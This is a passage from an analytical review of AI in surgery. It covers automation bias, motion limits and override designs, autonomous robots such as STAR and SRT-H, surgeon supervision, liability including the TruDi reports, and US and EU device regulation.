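These results support the modest claim that a team can run the system during surgery, but they provide little evidence about over-trust. One lead surgeon did all the operations, and Khan and colleagues say they paid less attention to cases in which the AI might have done better than the surgeon or improved a decision. They also make a narrower claim to be first than the hospital does, noting that another group had already used AI in live pituitary surgery, although that system drew boxes around structures instead of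 tracing them.

Showing the AI's output to trainees and nurses limits the direct harm from a wrong outline, because the person operating doesn't have to rely on it. A trainee who notices a disagreement can raise it with the lead surgeon. But trainees are the least able to recognise a wrong outline, and they may learn the wrong anatomy from it.

### Evidence for the remedies

**Showing uncertainty** has been tested in pituitary surgery, with limited success. *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, a preprint, describes an online experiment that randomised 70 clinicians to two versions of an AI display. One only outlined the sella. The other also labelled the outline's reliability and explained the model. Participants marked the sella on six video clips, first alone and then with the AI, whose outlines got worse from clip to clip until the last. Sixty-four participants finished.

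Median trust was 5 out of 7 in both groups when the AI did best, but fell to 3.00 with the extra information and 3.67 without it when the AI did worst. The information therefore helped people to distrust poor outlines, but it did not significantly improve their own outlines on either the best or the worst clip. The scores of the group with the extra information varied less on the inaccurate outlines, which may mean that fewer people made very large errors. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the explanation.

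A confidence label can also be misleading. The London system can show a figure such as "Sella: 92%", which is the network's average probability over the pixels it has labelled as sella. Such a figure can stay high when the network misses most of a carotid artery, because the missed pixels are left out of the artery's average, or when it labels the wrong tissue with high probability. Khan and colleagues state that the figure is not a direct measure of accuracy, but a surgeon could easily read 92% as the chance that the outline is right. That reading is safe only if the network is well calibrated.

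**Having the surgeon commit first**, by naming the structure before seeing the AI's label, should reduce anchoring on that label and leaves an independent judgment to compare with it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that hospitals can count how often advice turns a right answer into a wrong one.

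Having people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's advice is better supported as a way to measure automation bias than as a way to prevent it. All participants in the 2024 pituitary experiment committed first, and the AI still worsened students' scores on 22% of images. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the AI's outline first, so it can't show whether committing first reduced the harm. The thyroid review also describes a live ultrasound experiment in which 20 operators examined the same five patients. Their biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% after. Committing first did not make the advice useful there, partly because the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe.

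Surgeons who commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's advice may also become defensive about that judgement. Committing first suits a single decision, such as confirming the duct before the first clip, but can't work with an overlay that is always on. It is easy with a display on request, because the surgeon can name the structure aloud before pressing the pedal to show the advice.

**Training on failures** has the least evidence behind it. The London team practised on a simulator and were briefed on the system's limits, but the researchers did not compare them with surgeons without this preparation. Dratsch's experiment suggests that early experience may matter, because the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. No group saw errors from the start, however, so the experiment cannot show how much those ten suggestions affected the results.

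In a useful trial, one group of surgeons would practise on recordings with deliberate labelling errors, such as a main bile duct coloured as the cystic duct, and another group on recordings with only correct labels. Both groups would then judge new recordings containing correct and wrong labels. Researchers would need to count the correct labels surgeons rejected as carefully as the wrong ones they accepted, because training that only made surgeons suspicious would replace automation bias with under-use. The new recordings should include kinds of error the surgeons had not practised on, since unusual ducts will lead to errors that no trainer has foreseen.

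Training also has to preserve the ability to operate without advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes testing whether performance persists once the guidance is gone. A hospital could do this by switching the overlay off in some supervised operations and checking whether the trainee still finds the cystic duct.

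## When the machine limits or performs a movement

With decision support, the instrument follows the surgeon's hand in the same way whether the overlay is on or off. Software goes beyond advice when it slows the instrument, stops it, or moves it without the surgeon's hand. A wrong overlay harms the patient only if the surgeon relies on it, but software that acts on the instrument can injure tissue directly or block a movement the patient needs.

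The most limited form of machine control is a motion limit, a boundary in the robot's software that resists or stops an instrument. Engineers call it a virtual fixture or an active constraint. Cameras that steer themselves go further, followed by robots that carry out a single step, such as a row of stitches. Robots that perform a whole operation on a patient would go furthest, but they are so far only a prospect.

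### How a motion limit works

The software needs a surface in space that separates permitted tissue from forbidden tissue. Many times a second, it calculates the position of the instrument tip from the angles of the robot's joints and measures the distance to that surface.

A limit that only resists works like a spring. Once the tip is a distance *x* past the boundary, the motors push back with a force

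*F* = *kx* + *bv*

where *k* is the stiffness, *v* the speed at which the tip is still moving inwards, and *b* a damping constant that stops the tip from bouncing. With a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre, a surgeon holding the tip still 1 mm past the boundary feels about the weight of 200 grams. At 5 mm the force is five times as great, but a surgeon who pushes hard enough can still get through.

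A limit that stops the instrument can work by capping its speed. The software splits the surgeon's movement into a part that runs along the boundary and a part that heads towards it. It leaves the first part alone and caps the second at

*v*(max) = *cd*

where *d* is the remaining distance and *c* a constant. If *c* is 2 per second, a tip 10 mm from the boundary can approach at up to 20 mm per second and a tip 1 mm away at up to 2 mm per second. At the boundary the inward speed is zero, although the surgeon can still slide the instrument sideways.

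With some robots, the surgeon and the machine hold the same tool. In Becker's ASC's *Surgery's future gold standard*, Russell Taylor, a robotics researcher at Johns Hopkins University, compares this to "power steering in a car" because the robot follows the surgeon's hand. To enforce a limit, such a robot has to overpower the hand. In teleoperation, no mechanical link connects the surgeon's hand to the instrument tip, so the software can leave out the forbidden part of the movement. This makes an absolute stop easy to build, but the surgeon may not feel why the instrument has stopped unless the console returns forces to the hands.

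### From bone to soft tissue

Motion limits are already established in bone surgery. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) lists the Mako robot for knees and hips, Mazor for the spine and ROSA for the brain as systems that can support predefined paths and virtual safety boundaries. The surgical team can plan the boundary on a scan and transfer it to the patient by rigid registration, because bones, including the skull, keep their shape.

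In soft tissue, the software has to allow for a much larger error in the position of the structure it protects. The error budget for scan-based liver overlays gave a typical error of 6 mm. If such errors are equally likely in every direction, the boundary has to lie about 8 mm outside a duct's estimated surface for a 99% chance that the duct's true edge is behind it. With a typical error of 1 mm, 1.3 mm is enough. An 8 mm margin around the main bile duct could easily include the cystic duct, which the surgeon has to cut.

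Software can instead draw the boundary from live video, but then any recognition error becomes an error in the boundary. A vessel that the network misses is not protected, and a surgeon who is used to being stopped may assume that free movement is safe. In the London pituitary operations, the program's outline of the sella partly covered a carotid artery. If a robot had used that outline as its permitted zone, it would have let an instrument into the artery without resistance.

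### A bleed behind the boundary

Suppose a robot keeps all instruments out of a zone around the main bile duct and the artery to the liver. While the surgeon is freeing the gallbladder, a small artery tears and its end slips back into the zone. The surgeon has to reach in and hold it. Blood also covers the landmarks the software was tracking, so the boundary may no longer match the anatomy.

If the surgeon could not override the limit, the team would have to remove the robotic instruments and reach the vessel another way, perhaps by opening the abdomen. An absolute limit is easier to defend in a knee replacement, where the surgeon seldom has an urgent reason to cut bone outside the plan.

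An instant override, such as a pedal, lets the surgeon enter the zone. But a surgeon who has mistaken the main duct for the cystic duct can also use it. That surgeon is confident and will probably take the resistance for a false alarm, especially if the limit has already blocked several harmless movements that day.

An override with confirmation requires a further action, such as naming the structure aloud. If the vessel loses 5 ml of blood a second and confirmation takes three seconds, the patient loses 15 ml. That matters little to an adult's circulation, but it can flood the small area in front of the camera. If the system failed to recognise a spoken command, the delay would be longer. Voice control could also let someone activate a robot by accident, so Granados and colleagues want to restrict it to authorised users.

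| Design | Bleeding inside the zone | Surgeon about to cut the wrong duct |
|---|---|---|
| No override | The robot blocks the rescue | The robot blocks the cut if the boundary is right |
| Instant override | The rescue starts at once | The cut goes ahead if the surgeon trusts their own judgment |
| Override with confirmation | The rescue starts a few seconds late | The surgeon has a moment to reconsider |

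The two emergencies call for different designs, so it seems sensible to make the override depend on the action. Pressing on a vessel, grasping it and sucking away blood are urgent and mostly reversible, which favours an instant override. Clipping, cutting and burning are hard or impossible to undo. Once the surgeon is pressing on the vessel, he or she usually has time to confirm a clip, and the pause is useful because a clip placed blindly in pooled blood can close the main duct. Researchers could test this design on a simulator, with false boundaries as well as correct ones.

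The software should also wait until the instrument has left the zone before turning the limit back on. If a spring-like limit with the stiffness given above restarted while the tip was 10 mm inside the zone, it would push the instrument with a force of 20 newtons and could tear the vessel the surgeon had just secured.

### A camera that steers itself

Whoever moves the camera controls what the surgeon sees. In keyhole surgery, an assistant often does this, but assistants get tired and may misunderstand instructions. Many robotic camera holders avoid these problems but make the surgeon steer with a foot pedal or head movements. The simplest automatic systems keep the instruments in the middle of the picture.

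In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026) found that this rule is too crude. They tracked senior surgeons' eyes during simulated operations and surgical videos. The surgeons looked close to the tip of scissors or a clip applier but much further from a grasper. Their gaze was also 2.4 times closer to a suction instrument holding back a vessel or the ureter than to one holding back fatty tissue.

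The camera-control system identifies the stage of the operation, the instrument, its action and the tissue it is acting on. During fine dissection, the system keeps the working area near the centre of the view. When the surgeon is moving bowel out of the way or dealing with several bleeding points, it holds the camera still to preserve the overview.

Gao and colleagues tested the system while surgeons removed kidneys from two live pigs. A surgeon with 27 years of experience finished in 16.2 minutes, and the camera ran without intervention for 90.8% of that time, interrupted only when someone wiped the lens. A surgeon with five years of experience took 35.4 minutes and had to correct the view by hand four times, which reduced the camera's time without intervention to 76.6%.

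Most of the interventions followed unexpected events. In one, the bowel swelled and looked like connective tissue, which the training labels had grouped with the fatty tissue in front of the bowel. The system misread the scene and moved the camera when it should have kept it still. The less experienced surgeon's handling had contributed to some of these events, so automation worked least well for the surgeon who probably needed the most help. However, each surgeon did only one operation, so differences between the animals could also explain this result.

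For comparison, a human assistant held the camera while the team removed the second pig's other kidney. Gao and colleagues report a steadier picture and a lower workload with the automatic camera, but they compared only one pair of operations. The camera's movements did not injure any tissue.

Camera control is a sensible place to start with automation. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* argues that automating it relieves the surgeon of routine work without displacing surgical judgment, provided that the surgeon can take control back smoothly. The surgeon will also notice an unwanted camera movement at once. It is easier to miss the more serious error of a camera keeping the dissection perfectly centred while a bleeding point is out of view.

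### STAR and the row of stitches

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, was the first well-known robot to sew soft tissue by itself. Its developer, Axel Krieger, worked with colleagues to use it to join two ends of pig bowel, which requires many evenly spaced stitches. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* explains that STAR needs a human only to approve its plan.

In keyhole operations on four live pigs, STAR placed its needle more consistently than expert surgeons and made stitches that were more even in spacing and depth, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*. Even stitching is a measure of technique that should help a join to hold, but four animals are far too few to compare leak rates.

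STAR also often had to correct itself. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that in live animals it placed 66.28% of stitches correctly at the first attempt and averaged 0.34 hesitations per stitch. At that rate, about seven stitches in a join of 20 would need another attempt. If the errors were independent, the robot would place all 20 correctly at the first attempt in fewer than one join in 3,000.

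The conditions were also favourable. The team had to mark the tissue specially, and the robot followed a predetermined plan. Krieger compared this to teaching a robot to drive on a mapped route, according to Medical Device Developments' *Autonomous surgical robot reaches new milestone in gallbladder procedures*.

### SRT-H and the gallbladder

Krieger's group at Johns Hopkins then built a robot that learns from demonstrations and needs no markers. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on eight ex vivo pig gallbladders that had not been used in training. It completed its part of the operation on all eight.

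The part the robot performed consisted of 17 tasks, in which it grasps the gallbladder, clips the duct and artery, and cuts them. It did not include separating the gallbladder from the liver, or the dissection to the Critical View of Safety, in which a surgeon uncovers the duct and artery and gathers most of the evidence about which is which. The ZME Science headline *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* is therefore an overstatement.

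SRT-H uses two networks. The high-level network uses images of the scene to produce a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag for whether a correction is needed. The low-level network receives the corrective instruction if the flag calls for one and the task instruction otherwise, and turns it into movements of the robot's arms.

The researchers trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some demonstrations, they deliberately put the robot into a bad position, such as with the grippers misaligned, and then showed it how to recover. In one video on the *SRT-H* project page, the clip applier heads for both tubes at once, and the high-level network redirects it to one. In others, the robot recovers after the clip applier overshoots its target or the gripper fails to catch the gallbladder.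 The robot also coped with red dye imitating blood, which it had not seen in training.

Recovery matters because even a low failure rate adds up over a long sequence of tasks. If a robot failed 5% of its tasks and could never recover, it would complete all 17 only 42% of the time. If it recovered from nine in ten of those failures, that figure would rise to 92%. This assumes that the robot can recognise an error while it can still correct it, which is possible after a missed grasp but not after a cut through the wrong duct.

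Eight successes out of eight are impressive for a research robot but weak evidence of safety. With 95% confidence, they rule out only failure rates above about 31%. To show a failure rate below 0.3%, roughly the rate of major bile duct injury today, the robot would have to complete about 1,000 operations without a failure.

### What living tissue adds

A gallbladder on a bench does not bleed or move with breathing, and there is no warm, wet abdominal air to fog the lens. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that moving to living tissue brings several challenges and needs further study. ZME Science reports that the cameras on the robot's wrists were too bulky for keyhole surgery, and that the robot could request a tool change but needed a human to make it.

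Bleeding is harder for a robot to handle than breathing. Breathing under anaesthesia is regular, so the robot can predict the movement or wait for the pause between breaths. Bleeding changes the appearance of the whole scene, hides the structures that the robot is working on, and may require it to abandon the current task. Simulating bleeding with dye on the surface tests only whether the robot can cope with the change in appearance.

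Several groups have since automated single steps in live animals. *The surgeon's third hand* (2025), a statement from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), describes a robot that held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels. The robot learned in a simulator and needed no further training on real tissue. The university claims to be the first in the world to automate several kinds of task in a living animal, but it doesn't report the number of animals or a success rate. Gao and colleagues also cite live-animal work on suturing, injections into the retina and dissection of the cystic duct, which is the most relevant to the gallbladder.

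Training still takes a lot of work, since somebody has to perform thousands of demonstrations on a robot. *SurgVIL* (2026) aims to scale up this kind of learning with open-source surgical videos.

Automation of soft-tissue surgery in patients is more limited and follows a human plan more closely. Granados and colleagues include prostate surgery with the AquaBeam water jet among the tasks where automation may first prove worthwhile, because it improves precision while the surgeon remains responsible for the plan.

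### Supervision and takeover

A surgeon supervising a robot has to notice when an instrument is in the wrong place, when the robot is performing the right movement on the wrong structure, and when it is continuing a sensible plan after the tissue has changed. This is harder when the robot can correct its own errors. When SRT-H's clip applier headed for both tubes, a supervising surgeon would have had to judge whether the robot was about to correct the error or close the clip. Waiting could injure the patient if the robot didn't correct itself, but stepping in every time would defeat the purpose of automation.

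The experiments with STAR, SRT-H and the automatic camera tested the machines, not how quickly a supervisor can take over. The time available depends on the robot's speed:

maximum speed = safe distance / takeover time

Suppose a surgeon needs one second to notice a problem, another to understand it and half a second to stop the robot. A tip moving at 10 mm per second travels 25 mm in that time. If a vessel lies 2 mm away, the tip would have to move at no more than 0.8 mm per second for the surgeon to stop it in time. A speed cap near important structures can therefore make supervision practical, but it makes the operation longer.

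Another solution is for the robot to wait before any irreversible step. It could hold the open clip around the tube until the surgeon confirms the structure, so the surgeon would not need to react quickly. However, a surgeon who has approved hundreds of correct clips may approve the next one out of habit, without really looking at it.

Some researchers avoid a sudden handover by combining the two sets of movements. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes shared control that gives more weight to the robot when its confidence is high. In its simplest form, the instrument's velocity is

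*v* = *a* × *v*(robot) + (1 − *a*) × *v*(surgeon)

where *a* is the weight given to the robot, from 0 to 1. Suppose that *a* is 0.8 and the robot is advancing at 5 mm per second when the surgeon sees a danger and pulls back at 10 mm per second. The instrument keeps moving forwards at 2 mm per second. A confident error would thus overrule the surgeon at the worst moment, and networks can be more confident when they are wrong. Any such system needs a rule that a surgeon's attempt to withdraw or stop always takes full effect.

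Human oversight does not automatically combine the strengths of surgeon and robot. Granados and colleagues cite evidence from outside surgery that people working with AI do better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The results were worst in decision tasks. Frequent intervention may make a join worse if the robot is better than the surgeon at spacing stitches, and deferring to the robot may make the result worse if the surgeon is better at recognising a duct.

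### Keeping the skill to take over

Automating a step gives the surgeon less practice at it, though the surgeon may later have to perform it in an emergency. A surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year and lets a robot clip the duct in 95 of them would clip only five ducts by hand. Those five would probably include the most difficult cases, because the surgeon would take over when the robot was unsuitable or had failed.

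The fall in unaided polyp detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres is an uncertain warning, and it concerned visual skill rather than manual technique. Granados and colleagues want regulators and professional bodies to ensure that surgeons keep basic manual skills, and recommend simulations for the whole team. Hospitals could also reserve some ordinary operations for manual work. If surgeons practised manually only when the robot failed, they would have to relearn steps on the patients least able to tolerate a mistake.

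Simulation would have to include the handover from robot to surgeon. If the robot tears the tissue at the thirteenth stitch, the surgeon taking over must first work out which of the previous 12 stitches still hold, a task that doesn't arise when the surgeon sews the join from the start.

### What experts expect of the surgeon

Granados and colleagues expect surgeons to spend less time moving instruments and more time supervising. For each operation, the surgeon would choose which steps to delegate, based on their experience and the difficulty of the case. AI would propose several next steps, each with a probability of success, and the surgeon would select or change one. Granados and colleagues doubt that hospitals will rely on AI alone, because it performs poorly in emergencies and unusual cases, the surgeon usually understands the situation best, and liability would be unclear.

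Two parts of this forecast are hard to reconcile with the rest. Granados and colleagues want surgeons to match their trust to a robot's demonstrated reliability, but they also expect robots to go on learning during clinical use. If a robot changes from month to month, earlier measurements of its reliability may no longer hold, and the surgeon's experience of its errors goes out of date. They also hope that shared information will help nurses and assistants speak up, yet they recommend giving team members different AI output according to their role, to preserve a clear chain of authority. A nurse may then not see a warning that the surgeon has ignored, and so be unable to ask about it.

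Two commentaries published with *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* have different priorities, according to the journal's summaries. Taylor emphasises that the surgeon and the robot must share awareness of the situation, a clear statement of the surgeon's intent, and a model of the individual patient that keeps the robot within protective boundaries. He similarly argued in Computer Vision News (2021) that a robot can take over a step only if it and the surgeon agree on the patient's surroundings. Delegation, in his view, therefore depends on an accurate model of the patient, which recognition and tracking cannot yet reliably provide in soft tissue. Granados and colleagues rely more on the surgeon to choose the right amount of autonomy and to intervene.

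Zorawar Singh and Louis Kavoussi of Northwell Health, an American hospital group, think AI could make surgery more uniform and improve results, but they want safeguards so that surgeons can still innovate and develop the judgment needed to oversee autonomous systems. Uniformity and innovation can conflict because a robot trained on demonstrations reproduces the techniques surgeons already use.

Training raises a similar conflict. Granados and colleagues expect surgeons to delegate narrow, well-defined tasks first, such as suturing, stapling and steering the camera. Trainees learn to operate by doing many of the same tasks, so a hospital that automates them for efficiency also removes some of the practice trainees need to supervise the machine later.

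## Who is responsible when the advice is wrong

Suppose an overlay colours the main bile duct as the cystic duct, the surgeon clips and cuts it, and the patient needs a major repair. The patient could seek compensation from the surgeon, the hospital that bought the software or the company that made it. According to *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for the surgical society SAGES, formal precedent is scarce, so lawyers have to argue mostly from the ordinary rules of negligence. Under those rules the patient has to show that somebody fell below the standard of care, because an injury alone is not enough. For a surgeon, that standard is the skill and care of a reasonably competent colleague in similar circumstances.

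### The surgeon as final decision-maker

Traditionally, the surgeon is responsible. The surgeon makes the last decision before the clip closes and is the only person who can both examine the tissue and stop. When one person is accountable, that person has a strong reason to check the advice, and the patient knows whom to ask for an explanation. Courts have tended to agree. Hashimoto and colleagues note that judges have held doctors liable for relying on erroneous guidelines or diagnostic software, reasoning that doctors must verify critical information independently.

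Surgeons largely accept that they remain responsible when they use AI. The focus group study *Surgeons’ perspectives on liability for the use of artificial intelligence* involved 18 surgeons, 11 in the European Union and seven in the United States. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, they agreed on this point but were unsure about manufacturers' liability and thought that AI might change the standard of care. The same review cites a survey in which the American public and doctors both most often blamed the clinician for an AI-assisted error. In an Irish survey, *Comparative analysis of perceptions on artificial intelligence in surgery*, however, most surgeons and most medical students wanted several parties to share the primary responsibility for complications. Trainees were more worried about liability than consultants, although consultants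 usually carry the final responsibility.

The argument is fair to surgeons only if they could have known the label was wrong, had time to check it and were free to disagree.

Whether the surgeon could have known the advice was wrong depends on the error and on what the maker disclosed. A reasonable surgeon should doubt a label on a patient whom the leaflet excludes, but could not learn from any reading that the system might mislabel a duct variant the maker never tested. The surgeon may still find the error by checking for the Critical View of Safety, so surgeons could have known fairly often in gallbladder surgery and less often in operations without an established independent check.

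Guzman and colleagues write that surgical AI guides irreversible actions "where there is no time to cross-check", and they give a wrongly cut bile duct as an example. That seems too broad, even for their own example, because a surgeon about to clip a duct can normally stop, dissect further or take an X-ray. Time is short when an artery is bleeding. A court could reasonably expect a check before a planned clip and excuse the lack of one in an emergency.

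A surgeon's freedom to disagree with AI depends partly on the law. Cahill, MacAonghusa and Duffourc (2026), in *Surgery is Thinking*, argue that a surgeon who injures a bile duct might one day be liable for not using AI, if suitable software was available and a reasonable surgeon would have used it. The surgeon might also be liable for failing to realise that AI had distorted their perception. Hashimoto and colleagues add that, in a survey of the public, clinicians who rejected an AI's advice to depart from standard care were no safer from blame when the patient did badly. A surgeon who doubts an AI's label can therefore expect criticism whether they follow it or reject it, if the patient comes to harm.

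In principle, negligence depends on whether a decision was reasonable, not on whether it turned out to be right. A surgeon who checked the anatomy properly and was still misled may not have been negligent. If the maker also tested the program adequately and gave proper warnings, nobody may be legally at fault for the patient's injury.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes what happens when these conditions fail and the operator takes the blame anyway. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, the part that buckles in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and its makers, because blame falls on the nearest human, who had little real control. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected,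 and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. Elish argues that accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid too little attention to how automation had shaped their situation.

A heart surgeon expresses the same worry in Becker's Physician Leadership's *“Care smarter” is the right goal*: if a tool makes a recommendation the surgeon cannot question, "I will be the one defending the decision". Contracts can make the problem worse. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that companies may supply AI to hospitals on terms that disclaim liability or require the hospital to cover the company's losses.

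*Artificial Intelligence in Head and Neck Surgical Oncology* predicts that clinicians will bear more of the liability when AI only advises, and that developers or hospitals will bear more as the AI becomes more autonomous. Neither this division of liability nor the levels of autonomy account for how much an overlay can mislead a surgeon without moving an instrument.

Elish's idea does not excuse every surgeon. A surgeon who skips the Critical View of Safety because the program has already coloured the duct green has plenty of control and does not use it. The idea fits much better when the program leaves an unusual duct uncoloured and gives no sign that anything is wrong.

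The usual reply is that divided responsibility weakens care, because people who can share the blame take fewer precautions. A simple model shows when this is true. Suppose that a check before clipping costs *c*, lowers the probability of an injury by *p*, and that an injury costs *L*. A surgeon who cared only about money and had to pay a share *s* of the loss would make the check if

*s* × *p* × *L* > *c*

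If the check costs £100 and prevents one injury costing £300,000 in every 1,000 operations, it saves an average of £300 per operation. A surgeon who bears the whole loss makes the check, but one who bears a quarter of it saves only £75 and skips the check. In this example, sharing the loss weakens care once the surgeon's share falls below a third.

But the formula also applies to the maker. If the surgeon bears the whole loss, the maker has no financial reason to spend even £1 per operation on preventing wrong labels, except to protect its reputation. In practice, surgeons also care about their patients, and insurance weakens the financial incentive for both surgeons and makers. The reply therefore gives good reason to make surgeons bear a substantial share of the loss, but little reason to make them bear all of it.

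A better arrangement is to give each party duties of its own, so that one party's failure does not excuse another's. Hashimoto and colleagues assign them roughly like this:

| Party | Duty | Possible failure in gallbladder surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design and test the program properly and warn of its limits | It never tests the program on inflamed gallbladders and does not say so |
| Hospital | Vet the program, train staff, monitor performance, install updates and withdraw a program that does badly | It changes its cameras and does not check whether accuracy has fallen |
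| Surgeon | Meet the standard of care, with or without AI | The surgeon clips a coloured tube without confirming what it is |

All three failures can contribute to a single injury. The white paper gives the example of a bile duct injury that weak safeguards at the developer, the hospital and the operating table failed to prevent.

### The TruDi reports

TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, shows how hard it is to work out which party failed. Surgeons use it to see where an instrument is inside the patient's head, close to the brain and the carotid arteries. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. According to the company, the software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

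A Reuters investigation, carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared reports to the FDA before and after AI was added to TruDi. The agency had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in about three years without AI, and received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports, most of which alleged that TruDi had misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. A surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after injury to a major artery.

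Both stroke patients sued in Texas. The same surgeon had operated on them, in June 2022 and May 2023. One suit claims that the product was "arguably safer" before the software changes. The other claims that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denied the allegations and said in court filings that it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there was no credible evidence of a causal link between the injuries and TruDi or its AI. Both suits were continuing when Reuters published in February 2026, and its reporters could not verify the claims.

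The rise in reports, from roughly three a year to 25, cannot establish that AI caused the injuries. The reports do not include the number of operations that used TruDi. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would hardly have changed. Several reports can describe one incident, many incidents go unreported, and publicity can prompt people to report more. Most importantly, a report records only that something went wrong while a device was in use, and the FDA warns that such reports cannot be used alone to place blame.

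The alleged errors also do not clearly match the AI's purpose. Acclarent said the software labels anatomy and plans a path, but most of the reports concern the instrument's position. A navigation system without AI can also show an instrument in the wrong place because of registration error. The new software might still have interfered with tracking or led surgeons to trust the display more, but finding out would require the system's records of what it calculated and showed.

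The litigation also bears on the argument that the surgeon should have known. A lawyer for one of the patients told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If so, he may have had little reason to doubt the display. But he had been a paid consultant to Acclarent since 2014, and one suit claims that he had warned the company of unresolved problems before it added the AI. If that is true, both he and the company knew of problems that most surgeons would not have known about. Reuters could not establish whether he gave the warning, and his lawyer said that he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

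### Recalls and missing tests

Recalls are somewhat firmer evidence than incident reports because somebody has identified a fault. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices from all areas of medicine with the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). The total counts a recall once for each device it affected, so one fault in several products counts more than once. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls.

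Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all devices cleared through the same main route. Their timing suggests faults that testing before sale might have caught. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for the type of manufacturer, the period of clearance and the medical specialty.

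This does not prove that validation would have prevented the recalls, because careful companies may both test more and make fewer mistakes. A recall can also be a sign of good monitoring, since companies that don't look for faults will find fewer of them. The study left out software updates not labelled as recalls, so it may have missed faults that companies corrected quietly. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring tests on new patients, or clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data.

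### How a device reaches the American market

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, as *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* explains, and exempts many of the simplest from review before sale. Most of the others go through one of three review routes.

| Route | Type of device | What the maker has to show | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|---|
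| 510(k) clearance | Similar to one already on sale | Substantial equivalence to the earlier device | The Maestro system with ScoPilot |
| De Novo | New, with low to moderate risk | Reasonable safety and effectiveness, given suitable safeguards | The Versius robot |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials | Claire, for breast cancer margins |

Nearly all AI devices have come through the 510(k) route, which does not require a test on new patients. Makers can often rely on recorded data or on a technical comparison with an earlier product. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation quoted by Reuters, says makers satisfy the rules by citing earlier devices that had no AI capabilities. The route makes sense for a new clamp that closes like the old one, but less sense for a program that does the same job as its predecessor and can fail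 in new ways, for instance on a type of patient missing from its training data.

Regulatory clearance is weak evidence that an overlay prevents injuries, so it does not establish that a surgeon was careful to rely on the device or unreasonable to distrust it.

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software for health professionals can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it does not analyse medical images or signals, works with ordinary medical information, supports a professional's decision, and lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. A program that matched a patient's records to a published guideline could qualify, but a duct overlay could not, because it analyses images from the endoscope. The overlay would also struggle to meet the last condition, since a patch of colour does not show the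 surgeon the reasons behind it. The surgeon's ability to check advice is therefore a condition for lighter regulation, as it is for responsibility in the argument about blame.

Updates raise a further problem, since developers retrain programs after clearance. The FDA lets a maker submit a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the permitted changes and how each will be made and tested. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how this worked for a program that diagnoses a lung disease. The updated version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients who were not in the training data. The developers also had to show that it was no worse than the old version in particular groups of patients.

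The comparison by group is essential. The program in the earlier calibration example labelled the duct correctly in 855 of 900 routine patients and 45 of 100 with severe inflammation. If an update raised the first figure to 873 and cut the second to 35, overall accuracy would rise from 90.0% to 90.8%, but the patients at greatest risk would be worse off.

Guzman and colleagues complain that the rules don't make clear who must monitor performance and report faults when one company makes the equipment and another makes the software. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance, described in *From Bench to Bedside*, discusses plans for detecting falling accuracy after release. It is less certain whether the agency can supervise such plans. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that one unit specialising in AI devices had lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025. The health department replied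 that the FDA still applied the same rigorous standards and was recruiting.

### European law and Article 14

In the European Union, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The AI Act adds a second set of rules. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* explains that AI-enabled devices often count as "high-risk" under the Act, because device law already requires an outside body to assess them. A duct overlay would very probably count as high-risk.

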